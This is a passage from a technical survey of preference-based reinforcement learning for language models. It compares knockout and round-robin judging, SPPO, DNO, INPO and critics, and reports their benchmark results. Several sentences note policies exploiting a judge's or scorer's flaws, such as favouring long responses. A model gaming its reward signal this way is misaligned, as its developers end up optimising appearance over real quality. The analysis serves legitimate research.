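In a knockout, the program pairs responses at random, the judge picks a winner from each pair, and the winners go on to the next round until one is left. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses a knockout to choose the best of several answers, with a judge that reasons before it decides. On mathematics problems with eight candidate answers, the 32-billion-parameter judge reached 90.0% accuracy with a knockout and 90.3% with Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a score. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) likewise reports that knockouts rarely eliminate a strong candidate early enough to matter.

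A knockout tournament is best suited to choosing one answer. A training reward has to rate all eight responses, and a knockout gives little information about most of them. If the responses have a strict order and the judge is consistent, the best response always wins, but the second best reaches the final only four times in seven. One time in seven, it meets the best response in the first round and finishes level with the worst. Noise makes even the winner unreliable. A response that wins each match with probability 0.6 wins the tournament 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

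Theory also suggests that ranking all the options is harder than finding a good one. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of learning from comparisons, describes a knockout algorithm that finds a nearly best option among K using a number of comparisons proportional to K/ε², where ε is the tolerated error. For the companion algorithm, which ranks all the options, the bound on comparisons grows with K log K and 1/ε³, along with a smaller factor. Both results assume that preferences do not form cycles.

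The reinforcement learning run in *Reward Reasoning Model* compared each of the eight responses in a group with four others chosen at random, rather than using a knockout, and used the resulting Elo ratings as rewards. This takes 32 comparisons, four more than a round robin, but covers only about 23 of the 28 pairs on average because some pairs are compared twice.

*Tournament-GRPO* instead repeats the knockout with new random pairings and gives each response one point per win. Repetition removes the luck of the draw, but the result is still different from a win rate. After many knockouts with a strict order, and with both rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the advantages would be:

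| Place in the true order | Advantage in a round robin | Advantage after many knockouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.500 | +0.708 |
| 2 | +0.357 | +0.185 |
| 3 | +0.214 | +0.042 |
| 4 | +0.071 | −0.063 |
| 5 | −0.071 | −0.139 |
| 6 | −0.214 | −0.196 |
| 7 | −0.357 | −0.244 |
| 8 | −0.500 | −0.292 |

Knockouts make the fourth-best response less likely, even though it is above average. They reward the top response heavily and barely separate the bottom three. This scoring may suit a developer who cares mainly about the best answer in a group, but it optimizes a different objective from the preference game.

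The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports and scored them out of 100:

| Reward | Calls per prompt | Score after one epoch | Score after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scores (average of five methods) | 8 | 38.98 | 39.79 |
| Round robin | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| One knockout | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
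| Four knockouts | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

Three knockouts gave the best result in this table after one epoch but the worst of the four knockout settings after two. Each row for comparisons is a single training run, so differences of a few points may be chance. The row for individual scores averages five methods whose results vary widely, and one of them, GDPO, reached 50.71 after two epochs, slightly above the round robin. The same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, which may favour policies that learned its preferences.

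The setting with the fewest judge calls showed the judge four responses at once and kept two. It took three calls for a group of eight, and scored 48.79 after one epoch and 53.14 after two. If that result holds up, putting more responses in each call may reduce the number of calls more than a better-designed tournament of pairs would.

### Seeded knockouts

Seeding keeps the strongest responses apart in the early rounds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, do this for agents that plan trips and write research reports:

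1. The policy produces one response by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable token, and samples the rest of the group at random.
2. The judge compares each sampled response with the greedy one and scores both. It does this in both orders and adds the scores.
3. The program ranks the whole group by these scores, which gives the seeds.
4. The top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on, with winners advancing.
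5. Responses rank by how far they get. Average scores from their matches break ties.
6. The program turns the ranks into evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0, subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation.

Step 5 gives first-round losers different ranks, and step 6 spaces the ranks evenly. If the final order is correct, the rewards equal the win rates from a round-robin in which the better response always wins. But the spacing is the same when all eight responses are equally good, so those groups produce updates as large as any other. The policy gradient also requires random samples, and the group that updates the policy includes the greedy response, which is not a random sample.

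Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with groups of eight and compared its travel plans with those of stronger closed models:

| Scheme | Comparisons per group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Greedy anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (responses with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
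| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout almost matched the round robin with half the comparisons, and *ArenaFlow* (2026) later adopted the same design. However, the test set had 250 tasks, so if each counted as one vote, the standard error would be about three points, too large to separate neighbouring rows with confidence. The 5.1-point gap between the anchor and the round robin is the best available estimate of how much using an anchor reduces performance, but it applies to a greedy anchor, not a random one.

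The larger gain came from using the saved comparisons for larger groups. With 16 responses per group, the seeded knockout reached 41.8% and needed 30 comparisons, about as many as a round robin of eight. Total compute still rose because the policy had to generate twice as many responses.

### Replacing the judge with a scorer

Developers can avoid most comparisons during training by fitting a scorer, a model that rates one response at a time. One option is to have the judge compare a large collection of responses with a fixed opponent's, then train the scorer on the results to predict the win rate against that opponent. Collecting 100,000 comparisons would take about as many judge calls as seven round-robin updates, after which each update needs only 4,096 scores.

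Even with a fixed opponent, the scorer becomes less accurate as the policy starts to write responses unlike those in the scorer's training data and to exploit the scorer's errors, as happens with any reward model. If the opponent is the current policy, the correct win rates also change, but the scorer still predicts the old ones.

Regularly checking the scorer against the judge can catch this. A sample of 1,000 judge votes is about a fourteenth of what a round-robin update uses, and it estimates the scorer's average error with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Developers should include many responses with high predicted win rates, because a policy that exploits the scorer will produce more of them.

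Using a scorer also brings back two drawbacks of a scalar reward. It can't follow a cycle in preferences as the policy changes, and its average score varies between prompts, so it needs a group baseline instead of a fixed baseline of one half.

*IRPM* trains a scorer directly from human comparisons, without choosing an opponent. The scorer is a language model that writes a critique and then a score. It scores both responses in each pair several times. In the version that worked best, a score for the preferred response earns +1 if it is above the rejected response's average score, and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected response earns +1 if it is below the preferred response's average. GRPO then trains the scorer on these rewards.

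This extends Bradley-Terry by giving each response a distribution of scores instead of one fixed score. A version that used the Bradley-Terry probability itself as the reward collapsed because it kept pushing the scores further apart even when their order was already correct.

Scoring without comparisons was nearly as accurate overall as pairwise judging. After training on the same data, a 32-billion-parameter IRPM scorer averaged 77.1% on two reward-model benchmarks, compared with 77.7% for a pairwise judge and 71.6% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The pairwise judge beat the scorer by 4.7 points on one benchmark but trailed it by 3.5 on the other.

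During reinforcement learning, the scorer needed eight calls per prompt instead of the 32 in *Reward Reasoning Model*. Judging took 210 seconds per step, compared with 560 for another pairwise judge. Training the scorer took 22 hours longer, but training the policy then took 61 hours less. At 350 seconds saved per step, the faster judging makes up for the extra 22 hours after about 226 steps.

The policy trained with IRPM also improved more than the one trained with the reasoning judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, rising from 47.9% to 54.0% on a test of academic knowledge. But such questions have correct answers, so a single ranking fits them well. The result is weak evidence about tasks on which people's preferences conflict or form cycles, where a scorer is at the greatest disadvantage.

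### Splitting a fixed budget

The best split depends on how much compute it takes to generate a response relative to judging a pair. Developers should use more responses and compare each one only a few times if generation takes relatively little compute. If it takes a lot, they should compare each response as many times as they can.

Partial schedules between the extremes often make the best use of judge calls. The program can place the eight responses in a ring in random order and have the judge compare each with its two neighbours, which takes eight calls. Comparing each with the nearest two on either side takes 16 calls.

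The next table uses the earlier policy that produces good responses 80% of the time, and a judge that prefers good responses to weak ones 80% of the time. Every comparison updates both responses. The last three columns show the total compute needed to reach the same precision, relative to the schedule that needs the least in that column.

| Schedule for eight responses | Judge calls | Variance of the gradient | Cost if a response costs 0.2 calls | Cost if a response costs 1 call | Cost if a response costs 5 calls |
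|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate pairs | 4 | 0.0044 | 1.02 | 1.39 | 2.41 |
| One random anchor | 7 | 0.0036 | 1.29 | 1.43 | 2.12 |
| Ring, two opponents each | 8 | 0.0025 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.51 |
| Ring, four opponents each | 16 | 0.0016 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Round robin | 28 | 0.0012 | 1.44 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The ring takes one more call than the anchor scheme and is much better. An unusual response affects only two results in a ring, while an unusual anchor distorts all seven. A ring can also cancel position bias without a second call per pair. If every response comes first in one of its comparisons and second in the other, a constant bonus for coming first raises one of its results and lowers the other by the same amount.

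For self-play with a plain policy gradient, developers can divide the budget in five steps:

1. Time the policy and the judge on a real batch, and express the cost of a response in judge calls. Include the judge's reasoning and any waiting between rounds.
2. Choose a group size. Eight is a reasonable start, and groups can grow if the judge is the bottleneck in neither time nor money.
3. Pick the number of opponents per response from the cost ratio: two if judging costs several times as much as generating, four if they cost about the same, and all seven if generating costs several times as much.
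4. Divide the total budget by the cost of one prompt, which is K times the cost of a response plus the number of judge calls. The result is the number of prompts per update.
5. Spend anything left over on more prompts before paying for repeated votes on the same pairs.

Suppose a call to a reasoning judge takes five times as much compute as generating a response. A round robin on 512 prompts then takes the equivalent of 15,155 judge calls, including 819 for generation. With two opponents per response, each prompt takes the equivalent of 9.6 judge calls, so the same compute covers 1,578 prompts, and the variance of the average gradient falls by about 31%. The actual reduction may be larger, because the example treats all prompts as alike, and using more prompts also averages out the differences between them.

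Against a frozen reference policy, the sampled responses are not compared with each other, so the ring does not apply. A sensible start is to compare each sampled response with one stored opponent response and use the rest of the budget for more prompts. In either case, the relative time needed for sampling and judging can change as responses grow longer during training, so developers should measure it again and adjust how they divide the budget.

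## Turning win rates into a policy update

A policy gradient method uses each response for one small step and then samples new ones. SPPO, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) and related methods instead sample and judge a large batch of responses, then train on it for hundreds of steps. They therefore need a target for how much more or less probable each response should be by the end of those steps.

### The multiplicative-weights step

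The target comes from multiplicative weights, a classical algorithm for repeated games. In round t, it multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its win rate against the current policy, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

π_(t+1)(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t, where Z_t = Σ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

Here η is the step size and Z_t is the normaliser. In the earlier cycle, the policy answers with A 60% of the time and with B and C 20% each, and their win rates are 0.500, 0.433 and 0.567. One step gives:

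| η | New probability of A | New probability of B | New probability of C | log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 18.7% | 21.4% | 0.501 |
| 10 | 54.9% | 9.4% | 35.7% | 5.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 565 |

The new policy is the one that maximises P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t), so a large η means a weak penalty for moving away from the current policy. Rosset and colleagues use this to show that an exact step always helps. The current policy scores exactly 1/2 on this objective, so the new one must score at least as much:

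P(π_(t+1) ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + (1/η) KL(π_(t+1), π_t).

At η = 10, the new policy in the table beats the old one 51.8% of the time, and the bound promises 50.9%.

A language model can't take this step directly, because Z_t is a sum over every possible response. Taking logarithms isolates the problem:

log(π_(t+1)(y)/π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

The program can compute the log-ratio on the left for any policy, and the judge supplies an estimate of the win rate, so only log Z_t is unknown. Developers could estimate it from extra samples and judge calls, but the methods below either replace it with a constant or cancel it.

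### SPPO replaces the normaliser with a constant

Wu and colleagues set log Z_t to η/2 and train the policy to minimise the squared error

[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]²,

where P̂ is the estimated win rate. A response that wins half its comparisons has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same. Better responses have positive targets and worse ones negative targets.

Differentiating the square and reversing the sign gives the direction of the update:

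2η [P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 − (1/η) log(π(y)/π_t(y))] ∇log π(y).

When a round starts, π equals π_t, so the log-ratio is zero and the update is the policy gradient for the win rate with a baseline of one half, multiplied by 2η. Later in the round, the log-ratio acts as a KL penalty with coefficient 1/η. Nash-MD's update has the same form but penalizes distance from the reference policy. (The SPPO paper's version of this identity is missing a factor of 2, which only changes the effective learning rate.) Unlike an ordinary policy gradient, SPPO keeps training on responses from π_t after π has moved away from π_t.

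### Why the wrong constant can still work

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues calculate log Z for two extreme kinds of judge. If every preference is a coin flip, each response's win rate approaches one half as the number of sampled responses grows, so log Z approaches η/2. If the judge follows a strict order, the win rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and log Z approaches

log ∫₀¹ e^(ηx) dx = log((e^η − 1)/η).

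At η = 1, log Z is 0.54, close to η/2. But the experiments used η = 1,000, where log Z is about 993 instead of 500, because the exponential gives almost all the weight to responses with win rates near 1. With only five responses per prompt, 500 would usually be too low even if every comparison were a coin flip. In 98% of such groups, at least one response would win three or more of its four comparisons by luck, which puts the estimated log Z at about 698 or higher.

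SPPO can tolerate this error because the constant acts as a baseline. At the start of a round, the responses come from the policy itself, so the choice of constant affects the gradient's noise but not its average. For these first steps, one half is a better baseline than log Z/η, which Wu and colleagues call the best possible. Under a strict order, the mean squared advantage is 0.083 with a baseline of 0.5 and 0.326 with a baseline of 0.993.

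Once the policy has moved away from π_t, where the round began, the constant also affects the average gradient. Lowering it from 993 to 500 adds 493 to every target. Averaged over responses from π_t, this addition pushes the policy to reduce KL(π_t, π), so the "wrong" constant pulls the policy back towards π_t.

The targets are impossible to reach. A response with a win rate of 0.70 has a target of +200, which means multiplying its probability by e^200. If even 1% of the policy's responses had such a target, their new probabilities would add up to far more than 1. Training also stops long before the policy gets close to these targets. Each round makes one pass over about 20,000 prompts in batches of 64, or roughly 300 steps, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. If a response's log-probability rises by 5 during the round, the factor that multiplies its gradient falls only from 200 to 195.

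SPPO at η = 1,000 is therefore close to a plain policy gradient on slightly outdated samples. The learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy moves, and the penalty coefficient of 0.001 does little to restrain it. Such a large η is also far from the theory, in which η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds.

The choice of training examples causes a different problem. Wu and colleagues kept only the best- and worst-scored of five responses, to match earlier work on preference pairs. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. Suppose all five responses are equally good and a coin flip decides each comparison. The response with the most wins has an average estimated win rate of 0.76, counting its comparison with itself as one half, and a target of about +258. The response with the fewest wins has a target of about −258.

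PairRM returns probabilities, so its estimates contain less random noise, but selection magnifies its systematic errors in the same way. If PairRM overrates long responses, they will rank first more often and also have larger targets. Selection also weakens the baseline argument, which assumes that the training examples are random samples from the policy.

### Cancelling the normaliser

The other approach is to subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another. Both contain the same log Z_t, so it disappears. Write

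D(y, y') = log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y')/π_t(y')).

The exact multiplicative-weights step then satisfies

D(y, y') = η [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)].

This avoids having to guess the normaliser, but it controls only the gap between the changes in two responses' log-probabilities. A gap of 4 can mean that one log-probability rose by 2 and the other fell by 2, or that they fell by 10 and 14. In the second case, probability has moved to responses that the judge never saw. Wu and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer SPPO. They cite earlier evidence that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method for training on pairs, mostly lowers the probability of the losing response and barely changes that of the winner.

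DNO turns the equation into a classification problem. Its loss is the cross-entropy

−z log σ(D/η) − (1 − z) log σ(−D/η), with z = σ(P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)).

(Rosset and colleagues write η for what is 1/η here.) The loss is smallest when D/η equals the difference in win rates, as the exact step requires. The two responses can come from any source, including a stronger model, but the loss needs an accurate win rate for each against the current policy.

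### INPO: one vote instead of two win rates

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating win rates. Their method, INPO, also includes a KL penalty towards the reference policy μ, with coefficient τ. The ideal next policy is

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−β) μ(y)^β exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)), with β = ητ.

This starts from the same geometric mixture as Nash-MD, but it measures win rates against the current policy, so nobody has to sample from the mixture. For a pair of responses, define

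h(y, y') = log(π(y)/π(y')) − (1 − β) log(π_t(y)/π_t(y')) − β log(μ(y)/μ(y')).

For the ideal policy, h equals η times the difference in win rates. INPO replaces this difference with the outcome of a single comparison. If y_w is the winner and y_l the loser, the loss is

[h(y_w, y_l) − η/2]².

A single vote is enough because each response serves as a random opponent for the other. Let v be 1 if y wins and 0 if y' wins. Averaged over random opponents y', v − 1/2 equals the win rate of y minus 1/2. Likewise, 1/2 − v averaged over random y equals the win rate of y' minus 1/2. If we give every response a number f(y) and fit the differences f(y) − f(y') to v − 1/2 by least squares over many random pairs, the best f(y) is the win rate of y plus a constant. INPO does this fit with the policy's log-probabilities and multiplies v − 1/2 by η, which gives the target of η/2 for the winner.

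The cycle shows why the fit has to cover many pairs. B beats C two times in three, so a fit to votes on that pair alone would score B higher. But C has the higher win rate against the policy as a whole. If we weight each pair by how often the policy produces it, least squares gives f(A) = 0.000, f(B) = −0.067 and f(C) = +0.067, which equal the self-play advantages.

The argument requires two independent responses from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues call this crucial, but their experiments don't satisfy it. They sampled eight responses, compared them in pairs, and then ran one knockout among the winners to find the best response and another among the losers to find the worst. Including a final check that the best beats the worst, this takes 11 comparisons per prompt. Because the best and worst responses are far from random, the loss no longer fits win rates against the policy. Random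 pairs, or the ring from the previous section, would keep the guarantee and need fewer judge calls per prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game if the steps are exact and the log-ratios between policies stay bounded. With a step size of 2/(τ(t + 2)), the remaining KL divergence after T rounds is at most 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)), where C is at least 1. Their experiments lasted three rounds. At T = 3, the bound is at least 8 whenever τ is below 1, so we can learn little from it about the trained models.

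### Online IPO and IPO-MD

Online IPO, from Calandriello and colleagues, is closely related. If we set η = 1/τ, then β = 1, the current policy drops out of h, and the loss becomes

[log(π(y_w)/μ(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/μ(y_l)) − 1/(2τ)]².

INPO fixes π_t for a whole round, while online IPO samples new responses from the latest policy at every step. Like other self-play methods with a KL penalty, online IPO can converge only to the equilibrium of the regularised game. IPO-MD applies the same loss to responses sampled from Nash-MD's mixture policy.

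| Method | What the loss requires | Judging per prompt in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | A win rate for each response | 10 pairs among five responses |
| DNO | Win rates for both responses in a pair | One call that scores six responses |
| INPO | One vote on a random pair | 11 comparisons among eight responses |
| Online IPO and IPO-MD | One vote on a random pair | One comparison of two responses |

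These losses give similar updates at the start of training, when π, π_t and μ are identical, if the responses are random samples from the policy. For one pair, INPO moves the parameters by η times ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l), which is the two-sided policy gradient from the section on noise, up to a constant factor. On average, SPPO's update has the same direction, and the update from DNO's cross-entropy loss has nearly the same direction. The methods differ mainly in how quickly the update shrinks as the policy moves and in which responses they train on.

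With single votes, INPO's loss on random pairs is a sensible default. It needs no estimate of a win rate, and every comparison in a ring or round robin provides a valid training pair.

### How practical DNO departs from its theory

The version of DNO that Rosset and colleagues actually ran is an iterative form of DPO. In each round, it does the following:

1. The policy samples five responses per prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo writes a sixth, the "gold" response.
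2. GPT-4 Turbo reads all six together and scores each on a 6-point scale.
3. The program forms pairs in which the better response scores at least 5 and the worse one at least 2 points less. The required gap falls to 1 point if the better response comes from the policy.
4. It adds some pairs from earlier rounds, up to 30% of the previous round's and 15% of those from the round before. This is called look-back.
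5. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, −log σ(κD), where κ is a constant such as 0.1.

The DPO loss treats the winner as certain to be better, which amounts to setting z = 1 in DNO's loss. But two win rates can differ by at most 1, so z can't exceed σ(1) = 0.73. Rosset and colleagues point out that multiplying the win rates and 1/η by the same number leaves the ideal policy unchanged and brings z closer to 1. For two responses whose win rates differ by 0.5, z = 0.95 requires a multiplier of about 6. A larger multiplier weakens the guarantee, so they keep only pairs with a large gap in scores, for which a smaller multiplier should be enough.

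The substitution also removes information about the size of the difference in win rates. DNO's original loss gives each pair a finite target that depends on this difference. The DPO loss keeps falling as D grows, and at the start of a round it weights every selected pair equally, regardless of the gap in scores.

Scoring six responses in one call also departs from the preference game, because scores for any one prompt can't express the cycles that motivated it. The scores aren't quite fixed either. Rosset and colleagues saw the average score of GPT-4 Turbo's responses fall from 4.99 to 4.59 over three rounds, although those responses had been written in advance. The annotator may have judged them more harshly next to better responses, or the prompts in later rounds may have differed.

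The convergence theorem applies to an equal mixture of the policies from every round, but the practical version keeps only the policy that performs best on validation data.

The evidence for filtering by score gap is weak. In a one-epoch test with ordinary offline DPO, training on the 42,000 pairs whose scores differed by at least 1 point on a 10-point scale gave a win rate of 11.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 9.6% for training on all 63,000 pairs. If each of the benchmark's 805 prompts counted as one vote, the difference would be about 1.3 standard errors.

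### The results from 2024

Wu and colleagues also compared their Mistral-based SPPO model with their own iterative versions of DPO and IPO. All three methods trained on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, using a third of them in each round. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 started from 17.11% for the untrained model:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 |
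|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 2,163 characters |
| Iterative DPO | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% | 2,189 characters |
| Iterative IPO | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% | 2,760 characters |

SPPO was the only one of the three to improve in every round. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the win rate from 22.92% to 38.77%. But when PairRM judged the finished Mistral models, IPO beat SPPO in the third round. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long responses. If so, IPO maximised the training signal better, and SPPO's lead came from fitting PairRM's flawed preferences less closely.

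INPO looked stronger still in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Each method trained the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model for three rounds, with the same preference model as judge. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 16.0% to 42.6% with INPO, 32.8% with SPPO and 28.5% with iterative DPO. Replacing the preference model with a Bradley-Terry reward model lowered INPO's result to 37.6%, while removing the KL penalty lowered it only to 41.6%.

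Rosset and colleagues used DNO to raise the length-controlled win rate of Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 10.76% to 22.59% in three rounds. Six rounds with about ten times as many prompts brought it to 33.05%.

All these models are small and old by current standards, and the researchers who proposed each method also ran the comparisons.

### An independent test of DNO

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt the practical version of DNO from its published description. They ran all their experiments in 2024, with models from that year. Their main experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback for three rounds, using a different third of the prompts in each. GPT-4o wrote the gold responses and scored all six candidates from 0 to 6. Unlike Rosset and colleagues, they relaxed the 2-point gap only when a response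 from the policy beat the gold response.

They then used AlpacaEval's prompts to compare each model with GPT-4o and with an older model, GPT-4-0613. GPT-4o was the judge in both cases.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate over GPT-4o | Raw win rate over GPT-4o | Length-controlled win rate over GPT-4-0613 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, untrained | 31.71% | 35.51% | 49.64% | 2,237 |
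| DNO, round 1 | 39.01% | 43.04% | 61.44% | 3,281 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.57% | 44.66% | 64.87% | 3,626 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.32% | 48.26% | 70.18% | 3,786 |
| Offline DPO | 37.02% | 37.58% | 66.40% | 2,173 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, untrained | 41.40% | 39.94% | 55.23% | 1,873 |

The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than a model almost nine times its size from the same family. The win rate of a weaker model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, rose from 6.77% to 18.44% against GPT-4o, but its average response grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters.

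Tsai and colleagues also changed one part of the procedure at a time. These runs used a separate configuration, in which full DNO reached 43.90% against GPT-4o.

| Change | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNO, five samples per prompt | 43.90% | 41.77% | 5,324 |
| No gold responses | 36.97% | 40.91% | 2,648 |
| Gold response always counts as the winner | 35.17% | 41.99% | 3,207 |
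| One sample per prompt | 44.90% | 39.68% | 3,251 |
| Three samples per prompt | 45.96% | 41.37% | 2,700 |
| Seven samples per prompt | 44.15% | 38.75% | 3,116 |

Removing the gold responses lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6.9 points but the raw rate by only 0.9. The full procedure also produced responses twice as long, so most of the apparent benefit depends on how AlpacaEval corrects for length. Tsai and colleagues did not check that correction for responses this long. Dropping look-back had a clearer effect, lowering the length-controlled rate by 9.9 points and the raw rate by 3.5 compared with a matching run that also started from a fine-tuned model.

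The number of samples per prompt made little difference, even though the program selected about 6,700 pairs with one sample and 68,500 with five. With one sample, the annotator never compares two of the policy's own responses, so the procedure doesn't estimate a win rate against the current policy. The model did about as well without that estimate, so most of DNO's gain probably comes from contrasting the policy's responses with a stronger model's, and little from self-play. This reading is tentative because these are single runs with different numbers of updates, but it fits the drop in performance without gold responses.

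The annotator mattered more. When Llama 3.1 70B Instruct replaced GPT-4o, the trained Llama model reached 40.13% instead of 45.32%, keeping 62% of the original gain. The trained Mistral model kept 82% of its gain with Mistral Large as the annotator. Tsai and colleagues conclude that scoring doesn't need a proprietary model. They have no record of which model wrote the gold responses in those runs, so the conclusion doesn't extend to writing those responses.

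The largest weakness is that GPT-4o wrote the gold responses, scored the candidates, served as one of the opponents and judged the final comparisons. Part of the measured improvement may therefore be a closer resemblance to GPT-4o's style. The lower scores with open-weight annotators could reflect worse annotation or less of this resemblance, and the experiment can't separate the two. The gold response also came last in every scoring call, so any position bias would have systematically raised or lowered its score.

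Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once. The standard error of 1.76 points for the final raw win rate accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for differences between training runs. The increase from 35.51% to 48.26% is too large for prompt sampling to explain, but gaps of two or three points between configurations may be due to chance.

Their other baselines show how much tuning matters. The model trained with SPPO ended at 31.28%, slightly below the untrained model, although Wu and colleagues had used SPPO to improve a similar Llama model by almost 16 points. Tsai and colleagues searched over only two learning rates and draw no conclusion about SPPO from this result. The same caution applies to INPO's lead over SPPO, because Zhang and colleagues developed INPO and had to re-implement SPPO.

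None of these runs tested whether DNO handles cyclic preferences or evaluated the mixture of policies to which the convergence theorem applies. They support iterative training on pairs from a strong annotator, but they do not show whether the policy gets closer to a Nash equilibrium.

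## When a learned critic is still worth training

In self-play, the policy's chance of winning is one half before it writes anything. A constant or group-average baseline doesn't track how that chance changes as the response grows. A critic can predict the chance from the partial response, or developers can estimate it by sampling extra continuations and judging them.

### The value of a partial response

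Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, define values for win-probability rewards. Leaving out the KL penalty, the value of a partial response s is

V(s) = E[P(y ≻ ν)], where the policy continues s to produce y.

The policy starts from s, while the opponent starts from the prompt. If both continued from s in self-play, the value would be one half for every s, so a bad opening would not lower it.

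Suppose a policy writes a response in four steps, where a step could be a token, a sentence or a turn in a conversation. The chance of winning starts at 0.50 and moves to 0.58, 0.31 and 0.35 after the first three steps. After the fourth, the judge votes against the finished response.

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Advantage with critic, λ = 0 | Advantage with critic, λ = 1 | Advantage without critic |
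|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.08 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.31 | −0.27 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.35 | +0.04 | −0.31 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0 (loss) | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.50 |

At λ = 0, each step's advantage is the change in the chance of winning, and the four changes add up to −0.50. This assigns most of the decline over the first three steps to the second step and makes the first and third more likely. A critic-free method gives each of the four steps an advantage of −0.50.

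The critic-free update is still correct on average, but it is noisier than an update with an exact critic. After this first step the policy goes on to win 58% of the time, so over many responses the step's average advantage is 0.58 − 0.50 = +0.08 with or without the critic.

The last step's −0.35 may be mostly bad luck. If the finished response has a true win rate of 0.33, that step lowered the chance of winning by only 0.02. The other 0.33 comes from the judge's vote and the choice of opponent response.

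Sampling continuations avoids training a critic but takes many judge calls. With 25 votes before the second step and 25 after it, the estimated change has a standard error of 0.135, half the true drop of 0.27. Measuring the third step's gain of 0.04 with the same relative precision would take about 1,100 votes before the step and 1,100 after it. By comparison, a round robin among eight responses uses 28 calls for the whole prompt.

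### How much noise a critic can remove

With single votes and a baseline of one half, every step has a squared advantage of 0.25, so the total for N steps is 0.25N. With an exact critic at λ = 0, the squared advantages add up to 0.25 on average, however long the response, because the changes in the chance of winning are uncorrelated and their sum is the vote minus one half, which has a variance of 0.25. In the example, the totals are 0.20 with the critic and 1.00 without it. If all steps have gradients of similar size, an exact critic could reduce the noise by a factor of roughly N.

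Most of this reduction requires a low λ. At λ = 1, every step's advantage still contains the full randomness of the vote. For the earlier policy with good and weak responses, real differences between responses account for 0.0225 of the vote's variance of 0.25, so even perfect predictions could lower the mean squared advantage by at most 9%. Using ten opponents per response would raise this limit to about 50%, but would require ten times as many judge calls.

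Lowering λ relies more on the critic's predicted changes, which are tiny for individual tokens. If the variance of 0.0225 builds up evenly over 500 tokens, a typical token changes the chance of winning by 0.7 percentage points. If it builds up evenly over ten turns, a typical turn changes the chance by 4.7 points. A critic with errors of a few points could therefore separate good turns from bad ones, but its errors would be much larger than the effects of most single tokens.

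### Why the critic is hard to train

The critic's target changes whenever the opponent does. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and a partial response usually leads to a finished response that scores 1 point above the opponent's, which gives it a 73% chance of winning. If the opponent's score rises by half a point, the chance falls to 62%, and a critic that still predicts the old value is too high by 11 percentage points. In self-play, the target shifts like this every time the policy improves.

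Self-play provides one check on the critic that needs no judge calls. If the reward has no KL penalty, the critic should predict one half for every bare prompt. Any other prediction is an error, though predicting one half there doesn't show that the critic's later predictions are right.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) lists the resources needed to train the critic as a drawback of PPO. Standard mixed-precision training uses about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state, so a 7-billion-parameter critic needs about 112 gigabytes. A smaller critic needs less memory but may predict less accurately.

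The critic also has to average over opponent responses that aren't in its input. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, where they used PPO to train a policy on its win probability against a reference answer for each prompt. They tried two kinds of critic.

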